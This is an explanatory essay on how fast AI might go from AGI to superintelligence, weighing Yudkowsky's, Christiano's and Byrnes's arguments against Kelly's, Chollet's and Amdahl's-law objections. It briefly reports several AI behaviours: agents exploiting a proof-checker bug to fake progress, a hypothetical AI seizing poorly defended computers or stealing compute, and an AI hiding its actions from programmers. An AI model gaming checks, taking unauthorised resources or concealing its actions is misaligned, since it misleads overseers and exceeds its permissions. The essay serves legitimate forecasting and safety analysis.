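# From AGI to superintelligence in a day? Takeoff speed and the need for experiments

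## What AGI, superintelligence and takeoff speed mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work humans can. A superintelligence, or ASI, is an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly all fields, and on some definitions more capable than large organisations of humans. "Takeoff" is the transition from AGI to superintelligence, and takeoff speed is how quickly it happens. Some people expect it to take hours or days, because an AGI could improve its own software and each improved version could improve it further, until it was far beyond any human. Others argue that new knowledge, including knowledge of how to build better AI, has to be tested, and that tests take time and resources however fast an AI thinks. Still others expect takeoff to last months or a few years. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so the dispute rests on arguments, models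 and indirect evidence from current AI research. Part of it is also about definitions, since people who disagree about how long takeoff will last often measure it between different points.

### Where the two lines fall

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that people care about. Fitch puts this definition to him in an interview in *Letter from Utopia*. It is most naturally read as comparing the machine with individual people, so an AI that was a much better chemist, lawyer and programmer than anyone alive would qualify, even if a large university could still outdo it.

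*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), sets a much higher bar for superintelligence. It uses "AGI" for a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" for one that beats large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually all tasks. Its example is a group of tens of thousands of experts who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The 2010 limit prevents the experts from building an ASI to solve the problem for them. An ASI would reliably outperform that group in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. If the group has at least 10,000 experts, the ASI would do the equivalent of at least 100,000 expert-years of work within a year. A system that merely matched human experts in every field would fall between the paper's definitions of AGI and ASI.

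Two forecasters could agree on every detail of how AI will improve and still report different takeoff speeds because they chose different endpoints. One who measures until an AI greatly exceeds any individual might report a takeoff of a week, while one who measures until it exceeds the DeepMind group's imaginary research field might report three years. The starting point also varies. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* proposes measuring from AIs that can triple the labour going into research and development to AIs that strictly dominate top human scientists without necessarily being much smarter. That whole interval could be over before Bostrom's superintelligence arrives.

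An AI can also become more capable by becoming more numerous. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 5* describes Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and a quality superintelligence does intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of AGI copies, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would amount to ASI, even if each copy were only at human level. They estimate that a laboratory could run about twenty times more artificial researchers within hours by displacing other work from its computers, or within weeks by installing new ones. A twentyfold increase is far short of millions of copies, so it would not produce their ASI in a day,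 but part of the path from AGI to superintelligence might require only assigning more chips, without any new discovery.

### Good's argument

The idea that machines might cover this distance under their own power is older than the vocabulary. The statistician I. J. Good gave its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, still treats Good's passage as the basic argument. It runs as follows:

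1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. The design of machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

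Good does not say how long any of this would take. Step 3 is about designing a better machine, which can be done by thinking, and he does not mention building the machine or checking that it is better. Going from step 3 to step 4 also requires an unstated assumption that the rounds of improvement keep yielding large gains and do not get much longer. If each new machine took ten years to build and check, human intelligence might still end up far behind, but "explosion" would not describe the process well.

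Good's 1965 argument also starts with a very capable machine. A machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity already meets Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, so the argument begins roughly where Bostrom's takeoff ends. Good's earlier version, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), is more relevant to the present debate because it requires only a machine "good enough" to start designing a better one. An AGI might be such a machine.

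The process Good describes, in which AI systems build better AI systems that in turn build better ones, is now called recursive self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues use the term for more than an AI editing its own code. AI systems can also produce data from which the next generation learns. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, reached superhuman chess and Go by learning from its own games. Groups of AI systems can divide labour and put the resources this frees into further specialisation.

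Weak forms of the loop already exist, so we can infer little about speed from its presence alone. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter on takeoff, gives an example. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. This is recursive improvement, but the effect is too small for anyone to notice. Bostrom calls the point at which the loop becomes strong "crossover". Beyond that point, the system's own actions, rather than the work of others, mainly drive its further improvement.

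Most participants now use "intelligence explosion" to mean a sharp acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of progress into months or less. If the acceleration comes entirely from better algorithms, data and code on a fixed stock of chips, it is a *software* intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser (2012), by contrast, sets no time limit and requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. Recursive self-improvement need not lead to an explosion in either sense. Genewein and colleagues think it could accelerate without settling into any steady rate, taper out fairly quickly, or do anything in between.

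### Speed, continuity and date

Bostrom sorts takeoffs by duration. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The scheme omits takeoffs that last weeks. To judge which kind to expect, he uses an equation in which the rate of improvement is the effort going into improvement divided by the difficulty of improving. Going from AGI to superintelligence within a day would be a fast takeoff. Many people who reject that possibility expect a moderate takeoff, so evidence that takeoff would take longer than a day doesn't show that it would be slow.

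The word "slow" has since gained a second meaning. AI Impacts reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has been growing. A takeoff that Christiano would call slow could therefore be moderate by Bostrom's definition, and would feel like an upheaval to people living through it. AI Impacts adds that the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred at all are generally ambiguous. The proposed terms "long duration" and "short duration" takeoff are meant to avoid this confusion, and they seem sensible.

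A takeoff's duration is also separate from its continuity, meaning whether capability rises smoothly or in jumps. If some measure of capability doubled every two hours, it would grow about a thousandfold in twenty hours without any jumps. Conversely, one insight might produce a sudden leap, after which AI stays at the same level for years. AI's smooth improvement so far is therefore weaker evidence against a one-day takeoff than it may look.

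The speed of a takeoff also doesn't depend on when it starts. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) made the case that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century, based on estimates of the brain's processing power and of when computers would match it. Good also forecast a date. In a passage in organism.earth's collection of his quotations, he called it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that doesn't weaken the five steps above. People can also agree that superhuman AI will arrive but disagree about how fast the takeoff will be. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* grants that superhuman AI is quite likely to come, even if it takes decades or a century, but argues against a fast takeoff.

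### What an AI would have to test

How long a takeoff lasts depends on what an AGI would have to learn to become superintelligent and where it could learn it.

Changes to AI software are the most convenient to test because the whole experiment happens on computers. A researcher, human or artificial, who suspects that a new training method is more efficient can write the code, train a model with it and compare the result with the old method. This still requires computing power and waiting for the training run to finish. Genewein and colleagues note that even purely digital researchers running at superhuman speed would have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results, but consider this limit less severe for digital experiments than for physical ones.

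Claims about the world outside the computer have to be tested there, a constraint Genewein and colleagues call the "Embodied Bottleneck". An AI might propose new physical laws or biological mechanisms at digital speed, but testing them is slower, because chemical reactions and the movement of matter take time, and living organisms and weather are too complex to simulate precisely over long periods. Claims about how a market or a government will react raise a similar difficulty, as do better chips, which an AI can't use until a factory has made them.

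Genewein and colleagues say that whether any of this holds back the growth of intelligence itself depends on a hypothesis by their co-author Alexander Lerchner. He proposes that AI systems trained mainly on human writing cannot form basic concepts that humans have not already formed. If he is right, and if superintelligence needs such concepts, an AI would have to draw them from raw observation and check them against reality, so its intelligence might grow only as fast as empirical science does. If he is wrong, an AI might get a long way on software experiments alone.

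It is also hard to tell whether a newly built successor is better, even though the tests may run entirely on a computer. Researchers can measure whether a training method reaches a given score with less computing power, but there is no agreed measure of general intelligence, and above human level there are no human solutions to compare with. Strong optimisation also tends to find the flaws in whatever measure is used. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread through the group, though some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. A self-improvement loop that relied on that checker would have recorded rapid progress when there was none.

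Genewein and colleagues call this the "Evaluation Problem" and count it among the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. As one remedy, they consider judging a system by open-ended achievements such as scientific progress, which are harder to fake. But such achievements are rare, so feedback is sparse and evaluation is slow. If the achievement is in an experimental science, judging the successor also means waiting for experimental results.

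### A capable machine and a changed world

"Superintelligence within a day" can mean that a superintelligence exists by the end of the day, or that by then it also has new technology or power over the world. The first claim is only about what a computer system can do, while the second also requires things to have happened outside the computer. Writers often conflate the two. In 1959, Good went in a single sentence from an intelligence explosion to machines taking over all the problems of science and technology and people no longer needing to work.

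AI capability and its economic effects can grow at very different speeds. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI improves gradually for years, but its share of output stays too small to matter until shortly before it transforms everything. It is just as conceivable that capability might jump in a day and take years to change factories, hospitals and governments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, forecasts that AI able to stand in for human researchers will compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. This forecast is about the effects of such AI and doesn't specify how quickly the AI itself became so able.

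An objection to the second claim therefore need not apply to the first. Clinical trials take years and nobody can build a chip factory overnight, so there is good reason to doubt that a day-old superintelligence would have cured cancer or rebuilt the world's industry, but this doesn't cast doubt on whether it exists. Genewein and colleagues insist that an ASI would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", so a machine that had tested none of its ideas about medicine could still be one. To challenge the first claim, a critic has to argue that *making* the superintelligence involves slow tests, for instance because training runs take weeks or because nobody can quickly tell a better successor from a worse one.

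How cleanly the claims separate depends on where the threshold for superintelligence is set. Bostrom's definition concerns cognitive performance, and a mind might greatly exceed ours in that before it had learned anything new about the world. The DeepMind group's definition is stricter. Ten thousand biologists with ten years to spend on one disease would run experiments, and an AI that reliably outperformed them on that disease would need their results or some substitute for them. On that definition, slow laboratory work could count against both the existence and the power of a one-day superintelligence.

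## The case for a transition within hours or days

The best-known advocate of a very fast takeoff is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. He made the case in late 2008 in a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, and the two debated it again in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* collects their exchange. "Foom" is onomatopoeia for an intelligence explosion. The argument has five premises:

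1. A digital mind can think much faster than a human.
2. Anyone with enough hardware can copy it, so one AGI can soon become many.
3. It can edit its own code, whereas people cannot rewrite their brains.
4. It may find resources waiting for it, such as poorly defended computers, or data that people have gathered but not fully used.
5. It can put each gain to work on achieving the next.

None of these premises includes a length of time, so concluding "within a day" requires further assumptions. The people who made the argument were also less definite about speed than the word "foom" suggests.

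### The timescales on record

During the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky said that by "fast" he meant "a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". In *What I Think, If Not Why*, on 11 December 2008, he added that his core argument did not require even one-week speed and that a two-year foom would still support it. The important claim for him was that one AI project would pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson objected that if such an AI became visible one year into a two-year foom, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

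Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes a hard takeoff in which an AI improves itself "relatively quickly" by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing access to more computers. The AI later orders custom proteins from laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the proteins to build molecular factories. He gives no other duration in this scenario. So the AI might become superintelligent in less than a day, but it would need at least three days to obtain the new physical technology.

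Bostrom defines a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes to days. He thought people should take both fast and moderate takeoffs seriously, and he did not rule out a slow one. The essayist Scott Alexander defines a fast takeoff in his *Superintelligence FAQ* as one that takes "only days or weeks". In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he says Yudkowsky expects takeoff to last anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts measuring. In *Foom and Doom 1: Brain in a Box in a Basement* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes allows for anything from zero to two years.

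One day falls within all of these ranges, but none of these writers specifically predicts a one-day takeoff. Showing that takeoff could not happen in a day would therefore not refute most of what they believe.

### How much thinking fits into a day

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky compares computer chips that perform two billion steps a second with neurons that fire about 100 times a second "on a good day". The ratio is 20 million, but an AI wouldn't necessarily think 20 million times as fast as a person, because billions of neurons work at once. Yudkowsky suspects that the brain needs so much parallel machinery mainly to make up for its slowness, and that a well-designed AI on a midsize cluster could think much faster than a human with less total computing power. A commenter on his post disagrees, arguing that the brain's parallel machinery does real computation, much as a graphics chip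 does.

Suppose, for illustration, that an AGI thinks 10,000 times as fast as a human. In one day it would do 10,000 days' worth of thinking, or about 27 years' worth. At 100 times human speed, it would do a little over three months' worth, and at a million times, more than 2,700 years' worth.

Twenty-seven years is most of a scientific career, with no time lost to sleep or teaching. A thousand copies would do 27,000 person-years of thinking in the same day, but less effectively than a single mind thinking for 27,000 years, because some ideas depend on earlier ones and some copies would have to wait for others.

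The calculation also covers only thinking. Training a new model on a given set of chips takes the same number of hours however fast the AI thinks. As everything else sped up, steps like this would take up most of the day, an example of what computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Fast thinking makes a one-day takeoff imaginable, but 27 years of thinking is not equivalent to 27 years of ordinary research, which also includes time to run experiments.

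### Hardware and knowledge waiting to be used

Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* also describes an AI suddenly acquiring far more computing power. The AI runs on a thousand processors and improves itself so slowly that its planned changes would take another fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or legally rents a lot of computing power. Yudkowsky imagines a successful AI expanding onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, whereas human brains took five million years to grow about fivefold.

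The speed of the transition depends heavily on how well the AI can use the extra hardware. Yudkowsky suggests that for a moderately sophisticated AI, 10,000 times the computing power might make it only ten times as fast at improving itself. The fifty years of planned changes would then take five. To finish them in a day, the AI would have to speed up more than 18,000-fold, so a tenfold gain from hardware alone would be far too small. Yudkowsky expects further acceleration because every later improvement to the code would run on all the new machines.

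There is also good reason to doubt that such resources would still be available. In the *Superintelligence 6* discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one participant asks why a human-level AI that could read extremely fast would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. Similarly, developers who could improve a weaker AI by adding chips would already have added them. I think this objection has held up well.

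Developers already train their models on much of the public internet and run them on enormous clusters, well before anyone agrees that these models are AGI. An overhang could still exist if a new algorithm suddenly made much better use of the same chips and data, and Byrnes bases his version of the argument on that possibility.

### When each gain feeds the next

Feedback is the part of Yudkowsky's argument that could turn one-off gains into an explosion. Bostrom's equation gives a simple way to think about it:

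rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. Beyond crossover, most of the effort comes from the AI, so one can assume that effort grows in proportion to the AI's intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. If recalcitrance falls as the AI improves, intelligence grows faster than exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, it grows only linearly.

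None of this determines how long the transition would take. In the exponential case, the doubling time could be an hour or a decade, depending on quantities that nobody has measured for an AGI.

The equation also assumes that a single number can represent intelligence, and that the rate of progress is effort divided by difficulty (recalcitrance). A participant in the reading group asks why anyone should expect that. More importantly for a one-day takeoff, the equation has no term for waiting, so doubling the effort always doubles the rate of progress. If a test takes a week regardless of who runs it, the equation can only represent the delay as higher recalcitrance, as if more effort could shorten it.

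An example in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* shows why delays matter. In the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the breakdown of fission products. With the same multiplication but no late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast. The example illustrates that a return above one produces growth and the length of the cycle determines how fast, though Yudkowsky does not offer it as an argument by analogy. His hard takeoff requires an AI that can reinvest its gains quickly, without first building new chip factories.

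Yudkowsky has another argument for speed, which *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* summarises as "flatline, or FOOM". He argues that a process that improves itself should either level off or accelerate rapidly. He considers it very unlikely that diminishing returns would be just right to keep it at a pace humans find comfortable. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he notes that a two-gigahertz processor performs about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^19 in a century. He calls the range between them "a narrow window" and thinks an AI's takeoff would probably fall outside it.

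A commenter called Phil asked how Yudkowsky could say that the transition might take an hour or a day but not six months, when he had just said that nobody could predict its trajectory quantitatively. Yudkowsky replied that one can estimate the size of the keyhole an asteroid must pass through to hit Earth without being able to predict its exact path. The reply is fair, but the keyhole looks narrow only if processor steps are the right unit. If each round of improvement requires a week-long training run, fifty rounds take about a year, and a transition of that length requires no coincidence. Phil also pointed out that humans would do all the early work on the AI, so its development would at first be tied to human timescales.

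### Christiano's continuity argument

Paul Christiano made a similar point in a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky. He argued that before there is an AI that is excellent at improving AI, there will be one that is slightly worse at it. One can measure how well AI systems make further progress without human help, and he expects this ability to improve continuously, as other abilities do.

Suppose human researchers double the capability of AI once a year. An AI becomes the main source of progress when it contributes about as much as they do, and at that point it would also need about a year to double AI's capability. An AI that could do this in a day would be hundreds of times as productive as the whole human field, but a weaker AI, only as productive as the field, should already have become the main source of progress.

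Yudkowsky replied that he thinks things go "whooosh" at a sufficiently high level of ability, as they did when humans emerged from earlier hominids. He accepted that a slightly worse AI comes first, but not that it comes much earlier. He wrote that an AI able to hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its programmers will precede one that can hide its actions completely, but perhaps by only two hours. He also argued that a small improvement can cross an important threshold. His example was DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold, whose second version, unlike its first, was good enough to start replacing other methods.

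Christiano interprets the human case differently. He thinks cultural evolution took over from biological evolution roughly when the two were producing improvements at comparable speeds. He granted that an AI might go quickly from much slower than humans to much faster, but wanted Yudkowsky to give a model of how this would happen. Yudkowsky had written in 2008 that the gap between humans and chimpanzees only "lightly suggests" a critical threshold, because there had been enough time for a lot of complex adaptation.

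Christiano's argument is the more convincing one about what happens at crossover, provided that developers put the weaker AI to work. It is less informative about what happens afterwards. Suppose that the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The first ten doublings then take almost two years, and all the rest would fit into the next 17 hours, until some physical limit intervened. Whether doublings would shorten like this depends on the returns to research effort. If they did, someone who started measuring late enough could record a one-day takeoff even though progress had been continuous throughout.

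### Byrnes's argument from the brain

Byrnes argues for a sharp takeoff without relying on recursive self-improvement. He thinks very little research separates the first impressive AI of the right kind from a superintelligence. On his account, the critical part of takeoff is already over by the time an AI is excellent at AI research.

He expects the decisive system to use a learning algorithm more like the brain's than those of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. LLMs acquire abilities quickly by imitating human writing, but he expects existing human knowledge to limit how far they can go. He believes they will never become superintelligent, but does not argue for this. If he is wrong, LLMs might reach superintelligence first, by a different route from the one he describes.

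Byrnes's evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human brain. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and he regards it as more or less one general learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The design of the whole brain has to fit into a fairly small genome, and not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet people with this same brain design invented farming, science, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection with life on the African savannah. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that AI researchers have yet to find.

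The brain shows that a compact design can learn to do all these things, but it is weaker evidence that the last steps towards reproducing the design would be easy, and the speed of takeoff depends on those steps. Byrnes estimates that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years that he attributes to *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025. He thinks most of the work would come earlier, while the new approach still seemed irrelevant to AGI.

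Byrnes compares the new AI to AlphaZero, which had to reach the level of a skilled player without imitating humans, and then needed little more to become strongly superhuman. He argues that anyone who expects a gradual takeoff has to name an obstacle that would stop an AI that already impresses people from reaching superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of work, and he cannot think of one. If researchers did get stuck, he expects them to find the missing tricks in the 100,000 or so existing papers on how the brain works.

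Byrnes also guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch. With about ten Nvidia H100s, which are powerful AI chips, he thinks the training might take a couple of weeks. He puts the time from seeming irrelevance to superintelligence at no more than two years. At the low end, a single training run might produce an AI that is first clearly relevant to AGI and then superintelligent, "perhaps within the same week", without anyone having to redesign anything in between.

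The resulting AI would not know everything, but Byrnes imagines that it could study an unfamiliar subject for a day, the equivalent of months or years of human study, and then understand it better than experts do. Such an AI fits Bostrom's definition of superintelligence much better than it fits the DeepMind group's.

### Would the new method start small?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied in the comments that a weaker version of the new method would come first and would run on far more computing power. He expects someone to use a large cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers might also combine the early version with LLMs, which would smooth the transition further.

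An early system might need 1,000 times as much computing power as a human brain to match top experts, and closing that gap would take time, which is the obstacle Byrnes asked for. A simple core also doesn't mean that development will be quick. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern LLMs, but they still took years of research.

Byrnes answered that imitation would probably hinder a brain-like AI, and that an early version might precede superintelligence by only those 0 to 30 person-years. Another commenter pointed out that evolution proceeds by small steps, so the brain must consist of many innovations that were each useful on their own. A third replied that the order matters, because someone who copies a steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. A further objection under *Foom and Doom 1* is that much better algorithms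 may not exist. Several alternatives to the transformer, the standard LLM design, match its performance without substantially exceeding it, which suggests that most gains come from scale.

The closest observed example of a one-day takeoff is in the game of Go, though it involved only one narrow skill. By Greenblatt's reading of the published training curve, a version of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best in 25 hours. He warns that progress within one training run can look misleadingly fast, and Go programs had taken many years to pass through the human range. Go also has fixed rules and a definite winner, so the program could test every idea immediately by playing, which an AI learning to do science could not do.

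Greenblatt expects takeoff to last between six months and a few years, with some chance that it takes about a decade. He puts the chance at roughly 3% that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before a better-resourced group has built powerful AI. That estimate assumes other groups are not deliberately holding back.

### What a single day would require

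The estimates of how much research remains differ so widely that the choice between them matters more than the exact speed of thought. A thousand AGIs, each thinking 10,000 times as fast as a human, would do 30 person-years of thinking in about a minute and a half. A million person-years would take them 37 days, or one day if there were 37,000 of them. But a person-year of human research also includes building things, running experiments and waiting for results, which faster thought would not speed up by the same factor.

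Takeoff might still take only a day in two ways. In the first, described by Yudkowsky, the AI goes through repeated rounds of self-improvement. Ten rounds in a day would leave 2.4 hours for each, including any training and any checks that the new version is better. This requires large returns that do not diminish too soon, enough hardware available at once, and no essential step that takes more than a few hours. Fast thinking, copying and access to the code all help, but an AI could have all three and still spend months waiting for training runs.

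On Byrnes's account, a single training run takes the AI from human level to far beyond it. The AI would not need to copy itself or edit its code, and the only feedback would be ordinary learning. For this to happen within a day, the existing algorithm would have to cover the whole distance in the last day of training, using data or practice the run already supplies. His estimate of 0 to 30 person-years makes that conceivable, but most of the range allows for further human research, and therefore for a takeoff of months.

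## The case that experiments set the pace

A thousand fast AGIs might do decades of thinking in a day, but they would still have to find out which of their ideas were right. That is the starting point of the most common objection to a one-day takeoff, the experimental-loop objection. The loop is the cycle in which a researcher forms a hypothesis, tests it, reads the result and revises the hypothesis. The argument runs as follows:

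1. Getting from AGI to superintelligence requires knowledge that nobody has yet.
2. Some of that knowledge can only come from tests.
3. The length of a test depends on its subject, such as a cell that has to divide or a model that has to train, and not on how fast the tester thinks.
4. Some tests depend on the results of earlier ones, so researchers cannot run them all at once.
5. So takeoff lasts at least as long as the longest chain of necessary tests, however fast an AI thinks.

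These premises, like those of the argument for a fast takeoff, don't specify a length of time. They directly imply only that there will be some delay, which hardly anyone denies. The stronger conclusion, that the delay will last years or decades, requires evidence about how many tests are necessary and how long each one takes. Ruling out a one-day takeoff requires much less, since a chain of tests that lasts a week would be enough.

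*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues for something close to the strong conclusion. It holds that an AI could not replace most physical tests with simulations, which would need far too much computing power. The AI would also need power supplies, factories, staff and legal permits, which would realistically take "many years or even decades" to put in place. But the essay presents these delays as obstacles even for a superintelligence that "came into existence quite rapidly". It argues more briefly that takeoff itself would require experiments, because a mind has many specialised subsystems and getting them to work together would take a lot of trial and error. It doesn't estimate how much.

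One commenter countered that self-replicating machines that double every 100 seconds could build a huge arsenal within hours. That may be true of machines that already work, but the objection is about how the AI would develop a working design.

### Kelly on "thinkism"

In late 2008, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, published *Thinkism* on his blog, The Technium. He was attacking what he named thinkism, the belief that one only has to think about problems smartly enough to solve them. Kelly imagines that a smarter-than-human AI appears on 12 February 2045, the 97th birthday of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who hopes that such an AI will arrive in time to save him from dying. Kelly predicts that "not much" will happen the next day.

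His reason is that the AI would lack data. It could read everything ever published about ageing and still not know how cells age, because nobody has done the necessary experiments. Experiments on living things take what he calls "calendar time", at least days and often years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can run fast, but someone has to check them against the real things they represent, which can't be sped up. Kelly accepts that AI would speed up science, perhaps significantly, and only denies that discoveries would be instant.

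Kelly's thought experiment starts with a smarter-than-human AI that already exists. It is therefore a much stronger argument against the idea that a superintelligence could transform the world in a day than against the idea that one could come into existence in a day.

Kelly (2017) addresses this gap in an essay on what he calls the myth of superhuman AI. He argues that intelligence alone cannot solve the problem of intelligence, and that inventing new kinds of minds takes experiments, data and trial and error. The objection depends on this claim. Kelly says there is a lot of evidence for it but doesn't describe any. The claim is still plausible, because human AI researchers often guess wrong and so spend much of their time running experiments.

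Kelly's essay also argues more generally that a simulation can run faster than its subject only by leaving something out. A complete simulation of every molecule in a human body, he writes, would run slower than the body does. This is convincing for bodies but not for AI, because an AI is already a program, and a faster computer can run the same program in less time without leaving anything out. A similar problem does arise when researchers save time by testing an idea on a small model. The small model leaves out whatever appears only at large scale, so they eventually have to test the idea on a large one.

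### Chollet on bottlenecks

François Chollet, who created the neural network software library Keras, argued more broadly in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" that a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and their tools. Improving only the brain would be like speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory, which does not increase output if the rest of the line stays the same.

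In the interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet accepts that systems can improve themselves and that any problem-solving process can be accelerated. He expects no explosion, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. His main example is science, which builds on its own results and so should accelerate if feedback were enough. He thinks it has not, judging that physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950.

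Chollet mentions other bottlenecks besides experiments: scientists need longer training as knowledge accumulates, they specialise more narrowly, and larger systems have more trouble coordinating their parts. AIs would avoid at least the long training, since a new copy starts with everything the original knew. The history of human science is therefore weak evidence about how AI researchers would fare, unless one can show that experiments, rather than education or bureaucracy, held science back.

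Yudkowsky answered Chollet passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which his institute, MIRI, published. He broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear, but blames human bureaucracies for this. His best point is that the strong conclusion doesn't follow from the weak one. Everyone agrees that a mind needs some experience to solve a specific problem, but that doesn't mean it needs a lot, or that acquiring it takes "three decades instead of three days". Yudkowsky is right, and the point also applies to Kelly.

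He also argues that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them, which is why the world economy has kept growing instead of running out of wheat in 1200. The example shows that bottlenecks can be overcome, but it is no evidence that this happens quickly, because the economy took centuries to get around that one.

Chollet had written that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. In reply, Yudkowsky asks his readers to imagine AI researchers who think 1,000 times as fast as normal in a virtual world, where they have computers but cannot do new experiments in physics or biology. He expects that AI would then progress much faster, but perhaps only 50 times as fast, because the researchers would still have to wait for their computers. So he accepts that waiting would take away most of the thousandfold gain.

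### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers use a rule named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl to work out how much a program gains when only part of it becomes faster. It applies equally well to a research project. Let *p* be the share of the project's original time that goes on work an AI can speed up, and let *s* be the factor by which that work becomes faster. The rest, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before. The speed-up of the whole project is then:

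1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose 10% of a project's time is spent waiting for results, so *p* is 0.9. If everything else becomes ten times as fast, the project becomes only 5.3 times as fast. If everything else becomes 1,000 times as fast, the project becomes 9.9 times as fast. Even if the rest took no time at all, the project would be only ten times as fast, because the waiting would still take a tenth of the original time.

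The table gives this upper limit for different amounts of waiting, along with the shortest possible time to do research that used to take ten years.

| Share of original time spent waiting | Greatest possible speed-up | Ten years of research takes at least |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 years |
| 10% | 10 | 1 year |
| 1% | 100 | 37 days |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3.7 days |
| 0.027% | 3,650 | 1 day |

Ten years of research can therefore fit into one day only if waiting makes up less than 0.03% of the original time. That is one day of waiting in ten years, and it assumes that thinking is instantaneous. If the AI thinks 10,000 times as fast as a human, the thinking takes almost nine hours, which leaves about 15 hours for waiting, and few research projects involve so little.

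By the same formula, Yudkowsky's guess that thinking 1,000 times as fast would make AI research 50 times as fast implies that about 1.9% of the work does not speed up at all. Ten years of AI research would take about ten weeks, and even infinitely fast thinking would hardly shorten that. His figure is a rough guess about sped-up humans, and he expects AIs to have advantages besides speed. Still, by his estimate, fast thinking alone would not bring ten years of AI research close to one day.

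Amdahl's law is correct as arithmetic. If some waiting is unavoidable, it limits how much research can be sped up, however intelligent the researchers are. But the law doesn't specify how much waiting is unavoidable or how much research separates AGI from superintelligence. If Byrnes is right that this research could take close to zero person-years, there may be hardly any of it to speed up, and the limit would not matter much.

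### Work an AI does badly and work nobody can hurry

*AI 2027*, the scenario Byrnes contrasts with his own, assumes that AI will eventually make AI research hundreds or even thousands of times as fast. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* challenges these figures. In the discussion below the post, its author imagines AI research as 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. AI becomes vastly better than humans at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but gives little help with the remaining ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can become at most 100 times as fast.

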